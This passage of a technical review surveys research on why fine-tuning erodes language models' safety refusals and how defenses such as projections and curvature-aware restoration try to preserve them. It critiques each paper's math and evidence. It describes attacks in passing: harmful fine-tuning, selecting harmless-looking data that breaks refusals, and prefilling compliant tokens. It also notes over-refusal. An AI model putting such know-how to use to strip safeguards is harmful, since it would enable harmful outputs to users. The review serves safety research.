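Guessing among MMLU's four options would give 25%, so a score of 9.3% suggests that the model often failed to answer. The researchers read the outputs and found that such models frequently refused harmless instructions. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore come from over-refusal.

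To explain LoRA's advantage, Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each weight change with those of the original matrix. They scored similarity as the largest dot product between a direction from one set and a direction from the other. In the matrices where this score was highest, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They describe the LoRA update as nearly orthogonal to the model's existing transformations.

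Two random sets of eight directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically score about 0.04, so a score below 0.1 is close to chance. The score of 0.4 for full fine-tuning is more surprising. Eight directions also describe only a tiny part of what a matrix does. A full-rank square matrix responds to every input direction, so no update can be orthogonal to all of them.

An update orthogonal to a layer's strongest directions can still change outputs unrelated to safety. Suppose a layer multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 10 and the second by 1. Its strongest direction is (1, 0), so an update that depends only on the second coordinate would have zero similarity to it. If the hidden states for coding prompts lay along (0, 1), that update would change the layer's output for every coding prompt.

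The benchmark scores and hidden states are better evidence. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA generally changed the hidden states less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though its weight changes were larger in most layers. Mou and colleagues also trained LoRA updates on 4,000 examples each of finance and code. The safety update had the lowest similarity score and reduced general performance the least. This comparison provides part of the missing control for safety training, although the difference might arise simply because refusals are so uniform.

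### Defenses based on activations

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, choose the protected directions from activations instead of from a weight delta. Their method, GuardSpace, runs harmful prompts through the aligned model and records the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. It then builds a projection P that sends all these inputs to zero, and trains a LoRA update of the form BAP. Because PX = 0, the layer's output on the recorded inputs stays the same whatever values B and A take:

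(W + BAP)X = WX

The guarantee covers only the recorded inputs and their linear combinations. The method uses 520 prompts, and if they average eight tokens or more, they provide more inputs than Llama-2-7B's hidden states have dimensions (4,096). An exact projection could then remove the entire update, so in practice small components may have to count as zero.

After training on math data containing 20% harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe responses to 60.0% of malicious prompts with ordinary LoRA and 2.4% with GuardSpace. Math accuracy was almost the same, at 24.6% and 24.4%. Most of the protection came from the projection. With 10% harmful data, removing it raised the rate of unsafe responses from 3.6% to 52.0%.

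Ponkshe and colleagues found no selective protection with the same proportion of harmful data, but the two projections act on opposite sides of the weight matrix. Their projection removes output directions, so it limits the update in the same way for every prompt. GuardSpace removes the input directions that harmful prompts use, so the update can still change the output for math prompts in any direction, unless their hidden states lie entirely within those input directions.

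This explanation does not cover *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which used output directions and still reported that safety was separate from general ability. The method fine-tunes an aligned model on 500 harmful examples and reverses the weight change to get a safety vector. It then projects this vector onto the main output directions that the aligned model uses on 128 harmful prompts and their refusals, and adds the result to a model whose safety has eroded.

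For a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on medical questions, this raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 11% to 99%. BLEU, which measures how closely answers match reference texts, fell only from 0.44 to 0.42. An earlier method that adds the whole safety vector reached 91% but lowered BLEU to 0.18. In another test, training the original model to resist jailbreaks cut its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 68.3% to 20.0%. Adding only the projected part of that weight change produced the same refusal rates with a reasoning score of 68.5%.

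Restoring refusals in this way requires only that the chosen directions be sufficient to restore them. By contrast, the defense that Ponkshe and colleagues tested works only if harmful training does its damage through those directions and useful training can succeed without them. GuardSpace does not need directions specific to safety. It can succeed whenever a model can learn the customer's task in the remaining directions, even if the protected ones also matter for other tasks. A control projection built from harmless prompts would show whether protecting refusals depends on using harmful prompts. A projection fixed before training could become less accurate for new prompts as earlier layers change.

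### Does the training method decide?

The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning arose with the same model and safety data, so the training method does affect how much a safety update disturbs everything else. Nguyen and colleagues compared training objectives more directly in their study of how models compute refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B from their base models in three ways:

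- ordinary supervised fine-tuning
- supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each safety decision
- ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses

In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary supervised training and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from reasoning-based training. Because ORPO needs pairs of responses, it also used a different set of examples, so its results do not perfectly isolate the effect of the training objective.

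How well safety could be separated from general ability depended more on the base model than on the training objective. When the researchers steered the Gemma models towards refusal, MMLU accuracy stayed within a few points under all three objectives. In the Llama models, steering reduced accuracy from 35.5% to zero with ordinary supervised training, from 28.5% to zero with ORPO, and from 31.5% to 4.0% with reasoning-based training. Qwen's accuracy held up or collapsed depending on which layers were steered. Llama's scores after steering were far below chance, which suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers, so the drop does not show that steering erased knowledge. The same steering strength may also be a larger relative change in one model than in another.

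Later stages of training may change the refusal direction very little. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examined public checkpoints of the OLMo model. The base model had almost no usable refusal direction. After supervised fine-tuning it had one, which stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through DPO and reinforcement learning. The paper also reports that training on more varied refusal openings can raise the stable rank of the refusal geometry, so the geometry depends on the training data as well as the objective.

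Another approach is to make safety separable by design. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats safety and general learning as mixed together in ordinary weights, and rewrites those weights in new coordinates intended to keep safety separate from the new task.

### The alignment tax as an angle

The alignment tax is the capability that a model loses when developers make it safer. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, defines it with angles between directions in a hidden layer. Let v be a direction of length 1 along which the model becomes safer, and let each capability have a direction along which it improves. The tax rate is the squared length of v's projection onto the subspace C that the capability directions span:

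τ = ‖P_C v‖²

With one capability, the tax rate τ is the squared cosine of the angle between the safety and capability directions. If the KL penalty limits the total movement to a length B, the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). For a cosine of −0.6, τ is 0.36. Moving along the safety direction v gives a safety gain of B and a capability loss of 0.6B, while keeping the capability fixed reduces the safety gain to 0.8B.

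A cosine of +0.6 gives the same tax rate, but moving along v would then improve the capability by 0.6B. Because squaring discards the sign, τ measures how strongly safety and capability interact without showing whether they conflict. Young describes τ = 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a capability loss, but this is true only if the directions are opposed.

The limit on length is also a simplification, since a KL penalty allows more movement in some directions than in others. Young's more general version uses the Fisher matrix F, which changes the cosine between v and a capability direction c to:

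vᵀF⁻¹c / √(vᵀF⁻¹v · cᵀF⁻¹c)

Suppose v points along (1, 1) and c along (1, −1), with curvatures of 100 and 0.01 in the two coordinates. The directions are orthogonal, so the simple tax rate is zero. Accounting for curvature with the Fisher matrix gives a cosine of −0.9998 and a tax rate above 0.999. Moving along the second coordinate gives the smallest KL divergence for a given gain in safety, but it harms the capability. Directions that are orthogonal in activation space can therefore conflict almost completely under a KL penalty.

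Young also predicts how the tax changes with a model's width, d. If m capabilities have no real connection to safety and their directions are random, they add about m/d to the tax rate. For 100 such capabilities, that is 2.4% at a width of 4,096 and 1.2% at 8,192. Capabilities that inherently share features with safety add a fixed amount that does not shrink. The theory leads to four predictions:

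- Tax rates measured before alignment should predict which capabilities suffer most.
- In wider models, the tax should shrink for tasks such as arithmetic and translation but level off for persuasive writing and chemistry.
- Averaging the base and aligned weights in different proportions for each layer should help most when the angles vary between layers.
- If two safety goals pull a capability in opposite directions, holding that capability fixed should make the goals easier to achieve together.

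Young reports no experiments, and nobody else seems to have published a test of these predictions. He notes that the theory fits earlier findings, including the LoRA result, but does not count this as evidence because many other geometric models would fit them too. The first prediction would be hard to test as stated because it requires measuring a safety direction before alignment, and the usual method found almost none in OLMo at that stage. Researchers could instead measure the direction after supervised fine-tuning and use it to predict the capability losses that later stages cause.

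## Does curvature predict when further fine-tuning will undo safety behaviour?

Every exponential tilt has an exact inverse. If a developer trained the aligned model with the same β and the original rewards multiplied by −1, using the aligned model as the reference, the optimum would be the base model. In the three-response example, this multiplies the aligned model's probabilities of 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9 by 1/36, 1/4 and 1. Renormalizing gives the base model's probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the KL penalty for the return is the 0.91 nats found earlier.

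That figure measures a distance between outputs, but training changes weights. Suppose two models compute the logit for refusing as c times a weight w, with c = 1 in the first and c = 10 in the second, and w set in each so that the logits, and therefore the outputs, are identical. At the same learning rate, a training step changes w ten times as much in the second model, and each unit of change in w changes the logit ten times as much, so the logit moves 100 times as far.

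If a model had only one weight, a trainer could cancel a difference in curvature by adjusting the learning rate. In a large network, one learning rate has to suit many directions, and the steepest directions limit how high it can be. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds on standard results that the number of training steps needed depends on the curvature of the loss and the distance between the starting and final weights. It shows how to rewrite a model's weights so that its outputs stay the same but the curvature rises, which slows later training. Someone who knows the method can undo it by making the model somewhat larger.

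Two models with nearly the same outputs can relearn a lost skill at very different speeds. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's output probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model that had copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. The same pattern appeared with multiplication and division. These experiments tested lost capabilities, not refusals.

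### From safety loss to a sensitive subspace

A theory of reversal therefore has to follow the path through the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers one based on curvature. It measures safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses, and assumes that the aligned model's distribution is exactly the ideal one. The loss of safety is then KL(aligned‖new), the average of log aligned minus log new under the aligned model. For a small weight change δ, this is the Fisher quadratic form ½δᵀFδ, with F computed on safety prompts. A full return to the base model counts as a loss of 1.01 nats, compared with 0.91 if the aligned model came second in the KL divergence.

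Suppose that safety depends on only d sensitive directions out of n, and that further fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction. On average, a fraction d/n of the update's squared length falls in the sensitive directions. For 100 directions in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this fraction is about one in 17 million, so training on harmless data should almost never damage refusals. In practice, 100 ordinary instruction examples can be enough to break them, so real updates must be far from random with respect to safety.

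### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues explain the damage with three properties, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the Fisher matrix for safety has d eigenvalues (its curvatures along its main directions) of at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing. These d directions span the sensitive subspace.
- Initial orthogonality: at the start, the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in the sensitive subspace.
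- Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace. In symbols, ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ, where P projects onto the subspace and ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

The theory treats training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights move with velocity −g, and since g changes along the way, they also have an acceleration, ∇g g. After a short time t, the weights have therefore moved by approximately:

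δ(t) ≈ −t g + ½t² ∇g g

The velocity term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so the shift there comes mainly from the acceleration term and grows as t². The safety loss is quadratic in that shift, so it grows as t⁴.

An example with two weights shows this. Let a be a weight that helps with the new task, and let s be a weight that controls refusals and has a safety curvature of 100. Both start at zero, and fine-tuning minimizes −a − a·s. At first, changing s has no effect on this loss, so training only increases a. Once a is positive, increasing s also lowers the loss, so s starts to rise. After training for time t, a = t and s = t²/2 to leading order. At t = 0.1, s is 0.005 and the safety loss is ½ × 100 × 0.005² = 0.00125 nats. At t = 0.2, s is 0.02 and the safety loss is 0.02 nats, 16 times as much.

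If the gradient overlapped the sensitive subspace from the start, s would grow in proportion to t, and doubling the time would only quadruple the loss. Direct overlap is no safer, though, because its damage starts sooner. Under the fourth-power law, training looks harmless for a while and then damages safety quickly.

Springer and colleagues also use the theory to argue that projection defenses fail because they protect only the start of training. In the two-weight example, however, a projection defense that removes the s component from every update would keep s at zero throughout training. Such a defense fails only if the sensitive directions rotate during training, and that rotation is a separate mechanism from curvature coupling.

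### Gaps in the fourth-power law

The main corollary gives a lower bound on the safety loss proportional to λγ²t⁴. The factor of λ counts the curvature twice, because γ contains the square root of the Fisher matrix and γ² therefore already includes the curvature. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴, without the λ. In the example, γ is √100, or 10, and the loss is γ²t⁴/8, which gives the correct 0.00125 nats at t = 0.1. An extra factor of λ would make it 0.125. The correction does not change the exponent of t, but it does affect comparisons between models with different curvatures.

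The exponent is also in doubt, because the proof subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (100 times larger at t = 0.01, if the constants are equal). The lower bound can therefore be negative at small t, where the law is supposed to hold.

A small change to the example shows that this gap is real. If refusals depend on s − a²/2 instead of on s alone, the Fisher matrix, the initial gradient and γ are unchanged, because the extra term is flat at the starting point. The Alignment Instability Condition therefore still holds. But s and a²/2 both grow as t²/2, so they cancel, and the safety loss grows only as t⁸. The law also requires that the curvature of the safety outputs along the path does not cancel the drift into the subspace.

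Initial orthogonality is also only approximate. If s started with a velocity of 0.01, this direct movement would exceed the t²/2 movement from coupling until t = 0.02, and the loss would grow as t² during that period. The theorem covers only an unspecified interval of early training, so it can't give the number of steps before a model starts to comply.

The assumption that the aligned model is optimal for safety is also strong. The aligned model in the three-response example still complies one time in nine. If the ideal were never to comply, some small updates would make the model safer, and the loss would have a first-order term that the theory leaves out. Springer and colleagues give a weaker version in an appendix, but it still requires that no small update can improve safety to first order.

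Under this assumption, any change in the responses to harmful prompts counts as a loss of safety, even a change of wording. Suppose a model always refuses a certain prompt, and half of its refusals begin with "Sorry". If further training raised that share to 99%, the model would still refuse every time, but the divergence would be 1.61 nats. This is more than the divergence for a complete return to the base model in the three-response example.

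Gradient flow is another simplification. The Adam optimizer's first step depends almost entirely on the gradients' signs, so a task weight with a gradient of 1 and a safety weight with a gradient of 0.001 would move by about the same amount on that step. The update can therefore have a substantial component in the sensitive subspace even when the gradient is nearly orthogonal to it.

### The Fisher spectrum and the overlap score

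Springer and colleagues tested two parts of the account on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To check for low-rank sensitivity, they computed gradients on 100 safe responses, used random projection to compress the gradient for each weight matrix to at most a few thousand numbers, and built a Fisher matrix from the results. A few eigenvalues dominated for every type of weight matrix. Some of this concentration was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

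A comparison with another skill is more informative. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals with answers to science questions in an instruction-tuned model. The 64 largest eigenvalues in each matrix made up 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science answers. The estimated rank, another measure of concentration, was 8 for refusals and 11 for science answers. Safety curvature was therefore more concentrated, though not dramatically, and this may just be because refusals are so alike.

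Springer and colleagues defined an overlap score to predict which datasets would damage safety. They applied the same random projection to the weight change from further fine-tuning, δ, and computed δᵀFδ, which is twice the local estimate of the safety loss. They compared this score with the harmfulness of each model's answers on AdvBench, which another model rated from 1 to 5.

| Further training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
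|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 math problems (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca instructions selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky advice about money | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad advice about health | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
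| 100 harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the bad advice and the harmful answers had clearly higher overlap scores than the ordinary datasets. The selected Alpaca instructions made both models much more harmful, but their overlap was hard to distinguish from that of harmless data. The math problems had a low overlap, yet they made Qwen almost as harmful as the selected instructions did.

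Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces strong new directions that the original Fisher matrix does not capture, or that curvature coupling matters more when updates are restricted. The LoRA results contradict their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, since Llama's rating did not rise after training on summaries or math.

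They present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. A developer can compute it only from the finished weight change, so it isn't available before training starts. After training, the developer could instead run the model on a few hundred harmful prompts. The score also leaves out γ, the quantity that sets this theory apart from a simpler one based on direct overlap.

No experiment tracked the safety loss over time, so the fourth-power law remains untested. To test it, researchers would save the model at many points early in training and measure KL(aligned‖new) on a fixed set of harmful prompts. A log-log plot of this divergence against training time should have a slope of 4 if the law holds, or 2 if there is direct overlap. Researchers could also estimate the coupling from the product ∇g g, which requires only the difference between two gradients, taken before and after a tiny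 step along g. This avoids computing the full matrix ∇g, which is impractical.

### Flat curvature and fragile refusals

Guo and colleagues found a case where flattening sharp curvature did not protect safety behaviour, although it should if sharp curvature makes that behaviour fragile. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on additional refusals until no attacks from the HEx-PHI benchmark succeeded, which lowered the largest safety eigenvalues about 100-fold in most layers. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised the attack success rate to between 60% and 86%, depending on the model and the amount of safety training.

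The earlier example of a single refusal logit suggests why flatness is a poor guarantee that safety behaviour will survive further fine-tuning. At a refusal rate of 99.9%, the curvature is only 0.001, but lowering the logit by 6.9 brings the rate down to 50%. The quadratic formula predicts a divergence of 0.024 nats, while the true value is 0.685, almost 29 times as much. The curvature is low because the model is nearly certain to refuse, and it does not measure how far training will push the logit.

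The way Guo and colleagues measured safety curvature may add to the effect. They estimated it from gradients on refusals drawn from their own safety training data. A model that has learned those refusals well has small gradients on them, whether or not its safety is robust.

After the harmless fine-tuning, safety curvature fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the last layer. The corresponding increase for science questions was 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a pathway near the output that connects recognized harm to a refusal. However, they measured the rise after safety had already failed. A model that becomes less certain to refuse will have larger gradients on refusals, so the failure may have caused some of the rise. That alone would not explain why curvature fell in the middle layers.

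They support their account by copying the last layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the gap between the scores for refusing and complying. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the logits depend directly on the last layer's activations, and copying them would restore most of the outputs wherever the damage was.

Two of their other results bear on the Alignment Instability Condition. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data, and training Llama on these still gave attack success rates of 53–55%, compared with 63–83% for random examples. Selecting examples this way therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The remaining damage could come from curvature coupling or from smaller direct overlaps with the safety directions, since the least similar examples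 were not necessarily orthogonal to those directions.

They also fine-tuned with a method that seeks flat regions of the loss. After 100 examples, the attack success rate for the Llama model with the most safety training was 59.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 42.1% with the flatness-seeking method and 11.0% with LoRA. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 67.6%, 49.4% and 31.2%, respectively. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 examples also cut this model's MMLU score from 63.1% to 47.2%, so it damaged more than safety behaviour. The corresponding Qwen model is clearer evidence that safety is especially fragile, because it lost only five points on MMLU while its attack success rate rose from zero to 67.5%.

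Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

### Using curvature to restore refusals

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety is easy to restore because fine-tuning preserves the shape of the loss on harmful content. They fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and compared each model's loss on individual texts before and after. For harmful texts from HEx-PHI, the two losses had a correlation of at least 0.99 after LoRA and between 0.85 and 0.99 after full fine-tuning. For texts from Dolly, the correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.55.

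They then shifted the weights of a Llama model along two directions and mapped the loss over a grid. The pattern of curvature differed between the original and fine-tuned models by 1.5% for harmful texts and 20.4% for general ones. After LoRA training, the differences were 12.8% and 72.0%.

A model can keep its loss pattern and still become less safe. The LoRA models with correlations of at least 0.99 gave harmful answers to 21–26% of AdvBench prompts, up from 0–1.4%. Correlation ignores a uniform shift, so it would equal 1 even if every harmful text became more likely by the same factor. HEx-PHI also consists of instructions, and how well a model predicts harmful text does not determine whether it refuses.

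The restoration method itself makes good use of curvature. It raises the loss on 50 harmful examples while keeping the loss on the customer's task within a small margin. The update has the form:

δ ∝ H⁻¹ ∇L_harmful

H is the curvature of the task loss. The method approximates it from how gradients change over a few trial steps, including some on harmful data. As in dual steering, multiplying by the inverse of H favors low-curvature directions. Here, those directions barely affect the task.

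| Model and fine-tuning method | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | After restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, LoRA | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, full | 52.0% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, full | 42.0% | 10.5% |

A comparison on Llama-3.1 8B suggests that curvature matters. Following only the gradient that raises the harmful loss left the rate of harmful answers at 24.5%. The curvature-aware update raised that loss less but reduced the rate to 3.0%, so making particular harmful texts unlikely is evidently not enough to produce refusals. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions started at 51.8%. It fell to 30.5% with the gradient update and was 53.3% with the curvature-aware update.

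The restored refusals were still shallow. When Bach and colleagues supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, attacks succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before restoration and 47.4% for the original model. The method depends mainly on the curvature of the task loss, so its success shows that curvature helps in choosing a repair, but not that safety curvature could have predicted the damage.

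### Why small weight changes can still spill over

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, in a simple setting, keeping the weights close to the aligned model is not enough to avoid the problem. They define spillover as the average squared change in a model's outputs on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect.

The bound uses the gradients of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples. Gradient descent on a few examples moves the weights almost entirely within the space these gradients span. To correct a total error of size r on those examples, the weights must move by at least about r/σ, where σ is the largest factor by which the gradients convert weight changes into output changes. If every unit of movement within the space these gradients span changes the unrelated outputs by a root-mean-square average of at least γₒᵥ, then spillover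 is at least a constant times (γₒᵥ r/σ)².

For example, suppose a model's output is the dot product of its weights and its input. Training it to raise its output by 1 on the input (1, 0) moves the weights by (1, 0), which also raises the output on (1, 1) by 1. If all inputs were 100 times as large, the weights would move only 0.01, but both outputs would still rise by 1.

Awasthi and colleagues confirmed the pattern in linear models and in small networks with one attention layer, all trained on synthetic data. Penalizing movement away from the original weights substantially reduced that movement, but spillover remained large where the overlap was high. Distance between the inputs did not prevent spillover either, and in one set of tests spillover grew as the unrelated inputs moved further away. The theorem assumes a squared-error loss and few fine-tuning examples, and its bound weakens as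 examples are added. Nobody has tested it on a language model's refusals. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for activations in a language model. The model's harmfulness score rose from 12 to 59, while the distance between its activations and the aligned model's barely changed.

The *Safety Anchor* figures come from deliberately harmful training, so they show only that the size of a shift does not determine its effect on safety.

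The spillover bound applies when the fine-tuning gradients already overlap with directions that affect other behavior, a case that initial orthogonality excludes, and it does not involve curvature coupling. Researchers could tell which explanation applies to a given dataset by measuring how much of the first few updates lies in the sensitive subspace. If updates from harmless data overlap with that subspace from the start, the overlap is enough to explain the loss of refusals without the fourth-power law.

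## Which safety behaviours are undone first, and does training history explain it?

Overlap and curvature describe how an update can damage refusals, but they don't explain why such different datasets so often push a model in the same direction. The model's training history may be one reason. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens and safety training far fewer, so further fine-tuning may move a model back towards what it learned from most of its data.

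### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity and divide it into two parts. A pre-trained model tends to keep its original distribution during alignment (resistance), and a more thoroughly aligned model loses its alignment faster when someone trains it in the opposite direction (rebound).

Ji and colleagues' theory treats training as data compression. The best code for a text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a response with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits and one with probability 1/64 takes 6. Lowering the training loss therefore means compressing the training data into fewer bits. The theory represents pre-training, alignment and further fine-tuning as three datasets that one model of limited size compresses together. The probability the model gives a piece of text is the average of the text's frequencies in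 the three datasets, weighted by dataset size.

Suppose the pre-training data are k times as large as the alignment data, and a much smaller third dataset is added. According to the elasticity theorem, as the third dataset grows, the model's compression of the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as its compression of the pre-training data, up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes that response frequencies follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and many are rare. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. A dataset's size corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in KL divergence corresponds to how far the spring stretches. Stiffness times stretch is the same for every spring.

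A model with a single weight w shows how size can have this effect. Let the pre-training loss be w² and the alignment loss (w − 1)², and let the pre-training data count 99 times as much. The total, 99w² + (w − 1)², is lowest at w = 0.01. Lowering w by 0.001 from there raises the alignment loss by about 0.002 but changes the pre-training loss by only about 0.00002. (Here the pre-training loss falls, whereas in the theorem both datasets fare worse.)

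However, this model has hardly learned the alignment data, which favor w = 1. Developers train on alignment data last, which would bring w close to 1 and reverse the relation. Lowering w from 1 to 0.999 raises the alignment loss by only 0.000001 but changes the pre-training loss by 0.002. The theorem covers a model fitted to all its data at once, so it does not prove that a model trained in stages will revert to its pre-trained behaviour.

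### Experiments on rebound

The case for elasticity therefore depends on experiments. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though on the safety dataset the gap ranged from 0.3% to 17%. This loss is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the responses, so it would also be lower if the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

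In a test of rebound, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster after a little unsafe training. The decline then slowed and leveled off. The initial drop was also steeper as Qwen model size increased from 0.5 to 4 to 7 billion parameters, and as TinyLlama's pre-training increased from 2.0 to 2.5 to 3.0 trillion tokens.

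A model that starts out safer has more safety to lose, and training on unsafe responses should lower safety under any theory. The safety score also doesn't measure whether the model returned to its old distribution. In the three-response example, the minimal model and the aligned model both comply one time in nine, but their distributions are 0.49 nats apart. Ji and colleagues say they did not test elasticity across all of pre-training and alignment, and they leave how exactly it depends on model size to future work.

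### Rebound in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also found rebound, but they explain it without reference to the amount of pre-training data. A step of supervised fine-tuning raises the logits of the target tokens and lowers the logits of all tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Huang and colleagues call the effect of the first part on alignment the driving force and that of the second part the rebound force. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is:

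−a·n₁ + (1 − a)·n₂

Here a is the probability of an aligned response. The narrowness n₁ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the aligned responses, given that the response is aligned, and n₂ is the same quantity for the other responses. Suppose a = 0.9, the model uses the same words whenever it refuses (n₁ = 1), and its ten other responses are equally likely (n₂ = 0.1). The force is −0.89, which pushes the model away from alignment. With ten equally likely refusals, the force is only −0.08. If a falls to 0.1 with those ten refusals, the force becomes +0.08 and pushes the model towards alignment.

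The experiments used three base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained to be safe quickly became unsafe when later trained on unsafe responses, and models trained to misbehave quickly recovered when later trained on harmless ones. These results are consistent with the training-history explanation, because in both cases the models returned to roughly their original behaviour.

Huang and colleagues also varied how uniform the safety data were, from a single fixed refusal template to many styles. Among models with the same safety score, those trained on more uniform data lost safety faster, even when the later training used only harmless Alpaca instructions. This fits the predicted effect of narrowness. But the researchers had also used Alpaca to teach every model to follow instructions before safety training, so the harmless test was partly a return to familiar data. They did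 not measure the forces themselves, which would be impractical in a model of this size.

They also found that earlier training leaves traces that a safety score does not measure. They trained models to be safe, reversed the training until the score was back near its original level, then repeated the safety training. The longer the first round of safety training, the faster the models became safe in the second. The same happened with misaligned behavior and with positive or negative sentiment. Elasticity alone does not explain why models with the same score differ in this way.

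### Curvature along the way back

History and curvature could also work together. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examines Pythia-70M, a very small language model, as it returns to its pre-training data after fine-tuning. For a step of size η, the fine-tuning loss changes by approximately:

−η g_f·g_p + ½η² g_pᵀHg_p

The vectors g_f and g_p are the gradients of the fine-tuning and pre-training losses, and H is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If the two gradients are at right angles, the first term is zero, but the second term can still erase what the model learned. The one-weight model at w = 1 is an example, because its alignment loss has curvature but no slope there.

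The second term mattered more when fine-tuning data made up a larger share of the earlier training mix, and the curvature rose specifically along the direction of the return. This supports the view that curvature can cause forgetting without a direct conflict between gradients. But the model was training on its pre-training data again, so the experiment does not show that unrelated data would push it the same way.

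Fine-tuning settings also affect how much safety a model loses. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, lowered a 16% rate of unsafe responses by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. Two copies of a model with the same history can therefore lose different amounts of safety when fine-tuned on the same data, so dataset sizes alone cannot predict the loss.

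### A direction defined by history

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, tested more directly whether harmless fine-tuning moves a model back towards its earlier training. They hypothesize that long early phases of training create a "dominant manifold", a set of behaviors that later alignment only slightly displaces. They defined a reversion direction in the model's activations, pointing from the aligned model back towards a reference point for the earlier training, and measured the cosine between this direction and the drift in activations during further fine-tuning.

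The cosine between the drift and this direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20, so the share of the drift's squared length along the direction rose from 18% to 42%. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions.

Random directions are a weak comparison. In 4,096 dimensions, 99% of them would have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04 with any given direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated changes to a model could shift its activations in directions with a much larger cosine. A stronger control would be the direction towards a copy of the model trained for just as long on something else.

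The intervention is better evidence. Blocking movement along the reversion direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. It also changed the cosine at step 100 from 0.65 to −0.21, so the drift pointed slightly away from the earlier training. Some of the benefit may come from pushing the model in the opposite direction rather than from preventing it from reverting.

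Poppi and Lukas conclude that this direction helps cause early reversion in their setup. They do not claim that it is the only safety direction or that they observed the dominant manifold itself. They used one direction for the whole model, so their result does not indicate which behaviours should fail first.

### Which behaviors change most?

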